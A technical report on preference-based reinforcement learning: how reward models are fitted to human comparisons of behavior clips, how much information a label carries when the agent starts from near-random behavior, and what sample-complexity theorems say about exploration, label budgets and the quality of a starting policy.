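# Feedback efficiency and exploration in preference-based reinforcement learning without a behavioral prior

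## Learning a reward from comparisons of behavior

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that plays video games, on human judgments about which of two behaviors is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs someone to write a reward function, a rule that scores what the agent does, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Most people can tell when either has gone well, but few could write a function that computes this from a robot's sensor readings.

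The idea is older than that paper. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks, and their procedure is still the usual starting point. It relies on human answers, which take time and money to collect, so much of the later research concerns feedback efficiency, which is how well an agent performs for a given number of answers.

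### States, policies and returns

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, often by giving every action a probability. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random and the temperature swings widely. Over many episodes, it gradually shifts toward the actions that earned reward.

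The return is the sum of rewards along a run, and the agent tries to maximize the expected return. Most algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward *h* steps ahead by γ to the power *h*. With γ = 0.995, the value Christiano and colleagues used for their robots, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 61% of an immediate one.

In preference-based methods, a segment, or clip, is a short unbroken stretch of the agent's states and actions. A query is a pair of segments shown to a judge, and a label is the judge's answer. The label budget is the number of queries a method is allowed, or the number it used, to reach a stated result. The reward model is a function, now a neural network, fitted to the labels. The agent maximizes it in place of the missing reward function.

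### The loop

In the 2017 design three processes run side by side and feed each other:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the recorded behavior and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell".
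3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the answers collected so far, and the new model supplies the rewards for the first process.

The judges need no technical knowledge. Contractors judging Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, were told to prefer the clip in which its center moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by height.

Training starts with no human comparisons and no trained policy, so the first clips come from a randomly initialized network. Comparisons of these clips made up 25% of the total in the robot tasks. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 such comparisons and trained the reward model on them before any reinforcement learning, to lower the risk of getting stuck with a bad policy. The labeling rate then falls during training, reaching half its initial value by two million frames in the robot tasks. This leaves some comparisons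 for situations the agent reaches only once it has improved.

When the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout it, agents performed poorly because the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. The method also favored pairs on which several reward models disagreed, but this did not help reliably, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

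### From an answer to a reward

A label names the better clip. It gives no score, and it does not mark the moment that made the difference. To get from labels to a reward for each step, the method assumes that the judge's choices reflect a hidden reward summed over the clip. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the reward model's totals for clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is

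$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' Elo scores giving the odds that one beats the other. Training then picks the reward model that makes the actual answers least surprising, by minimizing the cross-entropy loss over the set of labels $\mathcal{D}$:

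$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \big( y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p) \big).$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first clip of a pair, and $y$ is 1 if the judge chose the first clip, 0 if the second, and one half for a tie. The data excludes pairs the judge marked "can't tell".

Suppose both clips last 15 steps, and the current reward model predicts 0.10 per step for the first and 0.02 for the second. The totals are 1.5 and 0.3, so the difference is 1.2 and the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first clip is 0.77. If the judge does prefer it, this pair adds 0.26 to the loss (in natural logarithms). If the judge prefers the second, it adds 1.46, and a tie adds 0.86. The unexpected answer also changes the model more, because the slope of the loss with respect to the difference is 0.77 in size, compared with 0.23 for the expected answer.

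The formula uses only the difference between the totals, so adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change the prediction when the clips are equally long. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned reward to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before giving it to the agent. They also assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, since people make mistakes at some constant rate even on easy pairs. This assumption lowers the prediction in the example from 0.77 to 0.74 and caps every prediction at 0.95, so one careless answer cannot dominate the fit.

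### Labels, hours and dollars in 2017

The label counts in that paper became the reference point for later work.

| Task | Human comparisons | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot benchmarks (8 tasks) | 700 per task | Mostly contractors; an author for two tasks |
| Atari games (7 games) | 5,500 per game | Contractors |
| Hopper doing backflips | 900 | The authors |
| Half-Cheetah running on one leg | 800 | The authors |
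| Enduro, keeping level with other cars | About 1,300 | The authors |

The 1,400 labels sometimes cited for the robot tasks came from a program that answered using the true reward. With 700 labels the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all the robot tasks, and with 1,400 synthetic ones they did slightly better than agents given the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. The method did less well on Atari games. With human labels the agent never beat the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, so small differences between human and synthetic labels mean little.

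Contractors took three to five seconds per answer, and the experiments with human judges needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. The paper estimates that 5,000 labels cost about $36, for five hours at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 of computing for a day's training. It concludes that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. That conclusion applies to untrained judges watching two-second clips at 2017 prices, and the cost comparison would be different if a surgeon or an engineer were judging specialist work.

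### Starting from scratch and starting from a prior

All of these agents began with random weights. An untrained robot controller applies more or less arbitrary forces to the joints, so the robot twitches and falls over, and the judge has to decide which of two falls looks more like a backflip. By contrast, a pretrained language model sampled twice on the same question can produce two readable answers, one of which may already be good.

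The difference is a behavioral prior, which is a starting policy that already produces sensible behavior often enough to be useful. It is usually learned from human data. Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020) built one for robot arms in *Parrot*. They trained a network on successful trials from many earlier tasks to turn random inputs into plausible actions for the scene in front of the arm, such as reaching for an object. A new policy could then explore by trying things that had been useful before, and it could still produce any action it needed. They compared this to language-model pretraining.

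A prior can make the right answer easy to find even when its output is in the wrong format. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model trained only to predict text. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with stray facts and calendar entries.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the preference loop to such models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started the policy as a copy of a pretrained model and reduced the reward as the policy drifted from the original. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the recipe that became standard: fine-tune the model on human-written demonstrations, fit a reward model to human rankings of its outputs, then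 optimize the model against that reward. Most of the outputs they compared came from models that had already learned from the demonstrations. The setting is also simpler because, as Lambert explains, the prompt serves as the state, the whole response counts as one action, and the response normally doesn't affect which prompt comes next. RLHF is now one of several stages in training language models.

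Usage of the two names varies. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the broader term, covering corrections and written comments as well as comparisons. In this report, RLHF means tuning pretrained language models with comparisons, and preference-based reinforcement learning means training an agent on a reward inferred from comparisons between its own behaviors.

### Three separate costs

A method can save human labels, steps in the environment, or computation for running the simulator and updating the networks, so calling it "efficient" is vague unless one specifies which. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's account of the backflip, reports about 900 human answers, given in under an hour, and about 70 hours of agent experience in a simulator running much faster than real time. On a physical robot, those 70 hours would mean 70 hours of wear and supervision, which could easily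 be a greater burden than the labeling.

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, distinguish query complexity, statistical complexity and computational complexity. In each round, their agent runs two policies and then decides whether to request a comparison. It requests one when reward models sampled from its current distribution differ enough in their evaluations of the pair, so it can keep gathering experience without using up labels. *SENIOR* (2025), a robotics method, also separates querying from exploration. One component chooses pairs that are easy to compare, and another steers exploration toward states people care about. The method was tested on six simulated and four real manipulation tasks.

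A method can also use more environment steps and computation to try to reduce the number of labels it needs. Before anyone judges the agent's behavior, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) lets it practice with a reward only for visiting unfamiliar states. This practice aims to make the first labels more informative.

### What is in dispute

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, stated that random exploration reaches few kinds of situation, so the clips look alike and the judge "can't convey much meaningful information". Lee and colleagues added that random behavior is incoherent and therefore hard for people to judge. Either problem can occur without the other, because varied clips can still confuse a viewer and clear clips can all show the same failure.

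Neither claim implies that learning from scratch fails, since the 2017 agents learned that way. The dispute is over how many labels are wasted because the agent starts out behaving randomly. In the robot tasks, 175 of the 700 comparisons came from the untrained network. If those taught nothing, skipping them would have saved 25% of the labels, so any larger waste must lie in the labels collected afterwards, while the agent still performed poorly. The question is how many labels go toward making up for the missing prior, and how far pretraining without human data, reusing old experience or choosing better queries can reduce that number.

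The evidence varies in kind and strength. Calculations with the Bradley-Terry formula show what one answer can reveal, given the rewards of the two clips. Theorems bound the number of queries an algorithm needs, under assumptions that practical systems meet only loosely. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025), for example, assumes a working reinforcement learning solver and analyzes how to pick informative pairs. Most experiments use a simulated teacher, a program that answers from a known reward function, because people answer too slowly for comparing many algorithms. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) made such teachers err, call ties, and skip pairs in which neither clip earns enough reward. A simulated teacher can test whether similar clips waste labels, but incoherent robot behavior cannot confuse it, so the claim about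 incoherence needs tests with people, and those are few and small. Label counts from language-model projects show what budgets sufficed in practice, but those projects differ from robot experiments in task, model and judge as well as in the prior. Experiments that vary the strength of the prior but keep the task fixed come closest to isolating the prior's effect.

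## How much one comparison of near-random behaviors can tell

Random exploration may reach so few states that the clips look alike and their labels provide little information. Ibarz and colleagues responded to this problem by adding human demonstrations. Lee and colleagues concluded that an agent that starts by exploring randomly needs many queries before it shows any progress. The argument is plausible, but "little" and "many" could mean a 10% loss in feedback efficiency or a hundredfold one. The Bradley-Terry model lets us calculate the size of the loss.

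### The information in one label

Suppose a clip's total reward is $w$ times a single feature, such as how far the robot moved forward, and the learner has to estimate $w$. Let $d$ be the first clip's value of that feature minus the second's. The judge prefers the first clip with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-wd})$.

Fisher information measures how sharply an answer discriminates between nearby values of $w$. To compute it, take the slope of the answer's log-probability with respect to $w$, square it, and average over the two possible answers. The slope is $(1-p)d$ if the judge picks the first clip and $-pd$ if the judge picks the second, so

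$$I(w) = \big[p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2\big]\,d^2 = p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

Information from separate labels adds up. After $n$ labels on similar pairs, the standard error of the estimate is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,I(w)}$.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the version of this formula for many features and use it to pick comparisons for language-model reward models. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the answer, which peaks at 1/4 when both answers are equally likely and falls to zero when the answer is certain. The factor $d^2$ grows with the distance between the two items. A good comparison therefore needs both an uncertain answer and items that are far apart. The paper illustrates this with a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how strong either player is.

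Near-random clips have the opposite problem. Suppose the true weight is 1, so that a difference of 1 between two clips leads the judge to pick the better one 73% of the time. A standard error of 0.5 would put the estimate about two standard errors above zero, enough to be fairly sure that moving forward is good. Reaching that standard error requires a total information of 4 from the labels.

If the clips differ by 0.1, the judge picks the better one 52.5% of the time. The variance factor is 0.249, near its maximum, but $d^2$ is only 0.01, so each label contributes 0.0025 and the learner needs about 1,600 of them. If the clips differ by 1, the variance factor falls to 0.197 while $d^2$ rises a hundredfold, and about 20 labels are enough. Labels on similar clips therefore contribute little because $d^2$ is small, even though near-random answers, taken alone, increase each label's contribution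 by raising the variance factor.

| Difference between clips | Judge picks the better clip | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 | Bits per label about the sign of $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 1,600 | 0.0018 |
| 0.5 | 62% | about 68 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 73% | about 20 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 92% | about 9 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 24 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 880 | 0.999 |

The label counts follow from a large-sample approximation, so the smallest ones are rough. For small differences the count grows as $1/d^2$, so halving the difference quadruples the count. The count is lowest at a difference of about 2.4, where the judge is right 11 times out of 12. Beyond that point, the judge's answers increasingly show only that $w$ is positive, not how large it is.

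If the two behaviors in each of the 175 robot comparisons from the untrained network in 2017 had differed by 0.1, those comparisons together would have provided roughly as much information about $w$ as two comparisons of behaviors differing by 1. The 0.1 is illustrative, since the real differences depended on the task, but it shows how a quarter of a comparison budget could yield almost no information.

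The last column gives mutual information, which is the average number of bits by which an answer reduces uncertainty about the reward. Here the learner knows only that $w$ is either +1 or −1, with equal odds. One label on a pair differing by 0.1 supplies about 0.0018 bits, compared with 0.16 for a difference of 1. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) derives a small-difference approximation that gives the same 0.0018, and a lower bound on the number of labels needed, whatever estimator is used. By that bound, determining the sign of $w$ with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 325 labels at a difference of 0.1, and at least 4 at a difference of 1.

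These figures also help quantify a remark by Ibarz and colleagues that preferences yield only "a few hundred bits per hour" from each person. A judge who takes three to five seconds per answer gives 720 to 1,200 answers an hour, and so at most 720 to 1,200 bits. At 0.16 bits per label, the hour yields at most 115 to 190 bits, and at 0.0018 bits per label, it yields one or two bits.

### Clips too alike to rank

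An uncertain answer is easy to mistake for an informative one. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found this mistake inside a popular rule for choosing robot queries, called volume removal, which favors questions expected to eliminate the most candidate rewards. They proved that showing the same clip twice is an optimal solution to the rule's own objective. Their repair is to write the information in an answer as a difference:

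$$\text{information} = \text{robot's uncertainty about the answer} - \text{person's uncertainty when answering}.$$

For two identical clips, both terms are one bit, so their difference is zero. For the pair differing by 0.1, the result is 1 − 0.9982 = 0.0018 bits.

Comparing two nearly tied clips can still be informative if the clips differ a lot on individual features. Suppose the judge gives speed and height a weight of 1 each, and one clip is better by 1 on speed while the other is better by 1 on height. The totals are equal, so the judge picks each clip with probability 1/2, but 16 such labels are enough to estimate the difference between the two weights to within 0.5. If the clips differ by only 0.1 on each feature, the judge's choice is just as random, but reaching the same precision takes 1,600 labels.

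Whether near-ties are worth labeling depends on the goal, which explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties are the informative pairs because their order is still in doubt. Their goal is to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a fixed collection, so they can't skip the close ones. In their analysis, too, a smaller gap requires a more precise estimate. An agent learning to run doesn't need to rank two nearly identical stumbles, so the labels can be used for other pairs.

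The same calculation applies to Lee and colleagues' other complaint, that random behavior is incoherent. In Xing's model, the judge responds to the true difference multiplied by an attention factor, which is small when the difference is hard to see. The information in each label falls with the square of that factor. If one flailing robot did better than another by 1, but the clips were so confusing that the judge registered only a tenth of the difference, the learner would again need about 1,600 labels. The learner cannot tell from labels alone which of the two problems occurred, because the labels depend only on the product of attention and difference.

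Judges also vary a lot in sensitivity. Xing analyzed an existing dataset in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The slope relating the true gap to their choices ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. For small gaps, this sixfold range means that the least sensitive judge would need to give 36 times as many labels as the most sensitive to reach the same precision. Judging bars is a perceptual task, so the range for robot clips could be quite different, and experiments would need to measure how often people fail to tell such clips apart.

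Clips can also grow more alike as training goes on, because a policy trained on the current reward model tends to repeat itself (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025, *PB²*). In the paper's two-dimensional navigation example, a single agent's runs bunch together in the region the reward model already scores highly. Training several agents, each with its own sampled reward model, barely helped because the reward models came out nearly the same. A behavioral prior that produces good but uniform behavior could have this problem too.

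### Clips that differ in the wrong ways

Comparing two clips can reveal nothing about the task even when they look very different. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person, with an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker also on the table. All that matters is that the arm keeps clear of the laptop and the person, stays at a suitable height, and holds the cup upright. They note that if the judge considers only the features in question and the two paths agree on those, the query "produces no information at all".

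Even a coin-flip answer can carry information. Suppose two paths differ only in their distance from the apple, by 1, and the judge picks between them at random. The Fisher information about the apple's weight is then 0.25, the most a difference of 1 can give. Sixteen such answers establish that the apple matters little, but they give no information about the cup. A learner that starts with many candidate features can use many labels ruling out features nobody cares about, even though every label scores well on a general measure of information.

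The extreme case is a task in which almost all behavior earns the same reward. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the combination lock as a classical example. At each step, the agent chooses between two actions without knowing which is right. The right one moves it forward, the wrong one ends the attempt, and the only reward comes after the last correct action. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a similar lock to show that exploring from scratch takes exponentially many attempts.

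With 20 steps, a random attempt succeeds with probability $1/2^{20}$, or about one in 1,049,000, so about one in 524,000 pairs of random attempts contains a success. If the judge cares only whether the lock opens, all the other pairs are exact ties. At three to five seconds per answer, a person would judge pairs for roughly 440 to 730 hours, on average, before seeing one that isn't a tie.

Christiano and colleagues used a simulated teacher on Atari games with rare rewards, where two clips often both earned zero. They found that such ties still informed the reward model as long as they weren't too common. A tie between a new state and a familiar one shows that the new state is worth no more than the familiar one. In the lock, though, the learner soon predicts a tie every time. From then on, each answer can add at most about 0.00004 bits, because it is almost always the predicted tie.

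Comparing random attempts is almost useless if the judge rewards only success, but the attempts do vary in how far they get. Half fail at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. If the judge could see this progress and preferred the attempt that got further, only a third of random pairs would tie. The learner could then work out the first action from a few labels, practice it, and move on to the next, so the number of labels would grow in proportion to the length of the lock.

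Something like this happened in Enduro, a racing game in which an agent exploring at random rarely passes other cars. According to Christiano and colleagues, the human judges tended to reward any progress toward passing, and the resulting agent outperformed one trained by the same algorithm on the game's real score. This was a single training run, but the explanation is consistent with the lock calculation.

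### One answer for many time steps

Each label compares the total rewards of two clips. Ibarz and colleagues used clips of 25 steps, so one answer gives at most one bit of information about 50 steps. In the formula for many features, each comparison adds information along a single direction, the difference between the two clips' feature totals. A reward with 10 unknown weights therefore needs at least 10 comparisons in different directions before the data can determine all of them, however decisive each answer is. Whatever the comparisons leave undetermined has to come from prior assumptions, such as a preference for small weights.

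All methods that compare whole clips face this limit, including those that start from a good policy. Random behavior makes it worse because its gains and losses partly cancel. Suppose two clips differ by 0.04 in reward at each of 25 steps. If one clip is consistently better, as when one robot walks and the other stands still, the gap adds up to 1, and the learner needs about 20 labels by the earlier calculation. If the advantage switches between the clips at random from step to step, as it might with two twitching robots, the typical gap is only 0.2, because the sum of independent gains and losses grows with the square root of the number of steps. The learner then needs about 400 labels, even if the judge sees both clips perfectly.

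Longer clips give differences between behaviors more time to build up. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame, and that beyond a certain length, the time people took to judge clips rose in proportion to clip length. They used the shortest clips in that range, because people spent most of their time on shorter ones working out what they were seeing.

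### Judges who never err

The calculations for small differences assume that the judge's answers are noisy when two clips have similar rewards. They don't apply if the judge always picks the clip with more reward, however small the difference. With $w$ equal to +1 or −1, one answer from such a judge about the pair differing by 0.1 would reveal the sign of $w$. That answer would provide a full bit of information, about 550 times as much as the noisy judge's answer.

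Bıyık and colleagues describe a question that would be informative if a perfect judge answered it, but not if a real person did. A household robot must learn how fast to reach for a plate, and the user's preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 meters per second. The robot asks whether the user would rather see 4.9 or 5.1. Either answer from a perfect judge would rule out half the range, and ten such questions would narrow the speed to about a centimeter per second, but a real person can't tell the two speeds apart.

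A label still gives at most one bit, and it gives the full bit only if the answer was completely uncertain beforehand and the judge is completely sure. Even a perfect judge can add nothing when two attempts at the lock have both failed. A noiseless judge can rank similar behaviors reliably, but their differences may still be irrelevant to the task, and each label still compares only their total rewards.

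A simulated teacher is often exactly such a judge, as it was in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. Experiments with this kind of teacher can show that poor coverage wastes labels, but they will understate the harm from comparing clips with similar returns. When Driss and colleagues made their simulated teacher inconsistent on such pairs, the performance of existing methods dropped substantially.

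### Where random clips already differ usefully

The diagnosis weakens or fails when reward is dense, meaning that nearly every step earns some. Forward speed is the standard example. After two random tumbles, one robot has usually moved slightly further forward, and a judge with a clear view can tell which. What the comparison teaches also applies to better behavior, because moving further forward is better whether the robot is running or falling. In the robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, the true rewards were simple functions of distances, positions and velocities, which helps explain why 700 labels were enough for those tasks despite the random start.

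That success doesn't show that the early labels provided much information. They may have provided only part of what was needed, since agents given only labels from the start of training did poorly.

Work on ordinary reinforcement learning also suggests that random behavior can be informative. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) computed exact solutions for 155 deterministic benchmark environments, drawn from Atari games, procedurally generated game levels and small grid worlds. For each action in each state, they calculated the average reward from taking that action and then behaving randomly. In 104 of the 155 environments, always taking the action with the highest average was optimal. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. A follow-up,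 *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), found that similar conditions hold in many environments with chance events.

These agents saw true rewards and could average over as many random runs as they liked, but a person answering queries cannot do that averaging for them. In the combination lock, the correct first action leads to success about once in 524,000 random continuations, and the wrong one never does. The lock passes the test because the best action has the highest average, but the margin is far too small to detect with a practical number of runs. Laidlaw and colleagues' measure of difficulty, the effective horizon, therefore also counts the random runs needed to detect the difference. The requirement is stricter with a human judge, because the difference has to be visible within a single pair of short clips.

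The diagnosis therefore applies most strongly to tasks where reward arrives only after a long run of correct actions and the judge gives no credit for partial progress. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two Atari games known for being hard to explore, come close to this. Ibarz and colleagues saw no progress in either game from preferences alone, even with 6,800 labels from an error-free simulated teacher.

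## What theorems say about exploration, labels and the starting policy

In the combination lock, random attempts almost never succeed, so comparing them gives almost no information. But an agent can explore systematically before anyone labels anything. If it can see which step it has reached, it can repeat the actions that worked so far and try a new one at the first step it hasn't solved. A failure there means the other action is right, so the agent opens a 20-step lock after at most 20 failures, compared with about a million random attempts. A judge can then compare an open lock with a closed one, which is the difference the judge cares about.

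Theorems about preference-based reinforcement learning extend this argument to much wider classes of tasks. They help distinguish the labels a task requires from those wasted through poor exploration.

### What a sample-complexity theorem asserts

A typical theorem covers every task in a stated class, such as all tasks whose reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. It guarantees that an algorithm that collects at least $N$ samples will, with probability at least $1-\delta$, return a policy whose expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best available. $N$ is a formula in $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, $d$ and other properties of the task. A lower bound shows that, for at least one task in the class, algorithms of a certain kind fail if they use fewer than $N$ samples.

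Most of these formulas omit constant factors, and the notation $\tilde{O}(d^2/\varepsilon^2)$ also omits logarithms. A bound of this form shows that halving the permitted error quadruples the samples, just as halving a standard error takes four times as many labels, but it doesn't give a label budget. "Samples" can mean labels, runs in the environment or generated responses, and the main results come from counting these separately.

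### Exploring first and asking afterwards

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate exploration from labeling completely. Their algorithm, REGIME, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features whose values it can compute but whose weights it doesn't know. It has five steps:

1. The agent explores without rewards or labels and builds a model of how its actions change the state. The model must be accurate under every policy the agent might later consider.
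2. Using the model, the algorithm searches for two policies whose expected feature totals differ most in directions that earlier pairs have left uncertain. It repeats this until it has $N$ pairs of policies.
3. The agent runs both policies of each pair once, which gives $N$ pairs of trajectories.
4. People label all the pairs, in parallel if they like.
5. The algorithm fits the weights to the labels with the Bradley-Terry model and returns the policy with the highest predicted reward.

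The search in step 2 keeps a matrix $\Sigma$ that starts as a multiple of the identity and grows with each chosen pair. It scores a new feature difference $v$ by $\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$, which is small in directions that earlier pairs cover. Suppose the features are speed and height, $\Sigma$ starts as the identity, and nine pairs have each differed by 1 in speed alone. Another difference of 1 in speed scores 0.32, while the same difference in height scores 1, so the algorithm looks for policies that differ in height.

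For a task with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, leaving out the length of a run and the sizes of features and weights, the requirements are

$$N_{\text{labels}}=\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right),\qquad N_{\text{runs}}=\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{|S|^2|A|d+\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $N_{\text{runs}}$ counts pairs of trajectories. The quantity $\kappa$ reflects the most lopsided comparison possible. It is the largest value of $1/[p(1-p)]$, the reciprocal of the variance factor in the Fisher information. If two runs can differ by at most 1 in total reward, $\kappa$ is about 5. It rises to about 150 for a difference of 5 and to about 22,000 for a difference of 10.

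For a maze with 1,000 states, 4 actions, 10 features and total rewards that differ by at most 1, the label formula gives about 2,600 and the formula for runs gives about 40 million, ignoring constants and the shared $1/\varepsilon^2$. REGIME learns the maze's layout without human help, whereas an earlier algorithm for the same setting required a label every time it gathered experience, so its label requirement matched the larger formula. Neither formula includes the quality of a starting policy.

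The small label count depends on having a small set of features. If nobody has supplied one and the learner gives every state-action pair its own weight, $d$ is 4,000 in this maze and $d^2$ is 16 million. So good features are also a kind of prior knowledge, although they describe what might matter to the judge, not how to behave.

Zhan and colleagues also assume that two difficult computations can be done. Step 1 needs a method of exploring without rewards, and such methods have proven guarantees only in certain kinds of environment. PEBBLE uses a practical counterpart, in which the agent practices with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, but it lacks the guarantee. Step 2 searches over all pairs of policies, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that there is no efficient way available to do this, even for tasks with a modest number of states.

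### Exploring with randomly drawn rewards

Their own algorithm replaces that search with ordinary reinforcement learning. In each round it fits reward weights to the labels collected so far, then draws random weights from a bell-shaped distribution that is wide in directions past comparisons have left uncertain. A standard solver finds a nearly optimal policy for the drawn reward. The agent runs this policy once and the previous round's policy once, and the judge compares the two runs. Because the agent competently pursues a randomly drawn reward, it gets to states that random actions would rarely reach.

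One variant centers the distribution on the current estimate, so that the agent performs reasonably well while it learns. Another centers it on zero and explores without regard to performance. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that $\tilde{O}(\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, with one label each, are enough for the second variant to return a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The labels don't affect the rewards this variant draws, so in principle people could give all of them at the end, as in REGIME.

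Compared with REGIME, the bound has one more factor of $d$ and one fewer of $\kappa$. With 10 features, REGIME's formula is about half as large when $\kappa=5$ and 15 times as large when $\kappa=150$. Both formulas omit constants, so they are more useful for judging which method suffers from lopsided comparisons than for predicting which needs fewer labels on a given task.

The proof assumes a solver that finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward in reasonable time. This is a strong assumption where exploration is hard, because the solver has to do the exploring. The experiments use PPO as the solver. Even with the true rewards, PPO failed to find an optimal policy in 60 of the 155 environments that Laidlaw and colleagues analyzed.

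A second algorithm adds experimental design, a branch of statistics concerned with choosing the measurements that teach most. It works in batches:

1. The agent collects pairs of runs without asking about any of them, until they would add a fixed proportion to the information already gathered. The measure of information is the determinant of a matrix like REGIME's $\Sigma$.
2. The algorithm picks the pair that would raise the determinant most, then the next, and so on. It may pick the same pair more than once.
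3. It stops as soon as the chosen pairs are as informative as labeling every pair once would have been, and sends them to the judge.
4. It refits the reward to the labels and starts a new batch.

The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so people can label many pairs at a sitting. The theorem bounds regret, the total shortfall in return over training, but doesn't guarantee fewer labels. In the worst case, keeping regret proportional to the square root of the number of rounds requires a number of labels proportional to the number of rounds. However, on Cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the algorithm performed best of the three versions tested and used far fewer labels. Each version was run ten times with a simulated teacher. Cartpole is an easy task, so the result shows that the selection step can save labels but not that it handles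 hard exploration.

### How well a starting policy covers good behavior

A language model starts with a policy worth keeping, and theorems about RLHF include its quality as a variable. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the starting model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Rewards $r(x,y)$ lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the starting one. A small $\beta$ lets the policy move further. The best policy under this objective is

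$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which this policy raises the probability of any response:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

It is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the starting model before getting a good one. It is at most $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$, because $e^{r/\beta}$ never exceeds that value and $Z$ is at least 1.

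Most RLHF methods explore passively, which means that they collect feedback on whatever the current policy happens to produce. The robot and Atari agents of 2017 did the same. A representative method is Online DPO, where DPO stands for direct preference optimization, a way of training the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. Each round, Online DPO draws two responses from the current policy, gets feedback on them and retrains. For some tasks, the amount of feedback it needs is at least of the order

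$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\ \exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}\right)\right\}.$$

Suppose the coefficient is 1,000 and $R_{\max}/\beta$ is 10. Then $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ is about 22,000, so the minimum of the two is 1,000. If every response earns either $R_{\max}$ or nothing, a coefficient of 1,000 means that about one response in 1,050 earns $R_{\max}$. The passive learner needs on the order of 1,000 pieces of feedback because most of them concern responses that earn nothing.

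If the starting policy makes 20 binary choices uniformly at random and only one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences is correct, a policy that always finds that sequence raises its probability by a factor of about a million. With $R_{\max}/\beta$ still at 10, though, the exponential cap limits the coefficient to about 22,000, and the exact value is just below that.

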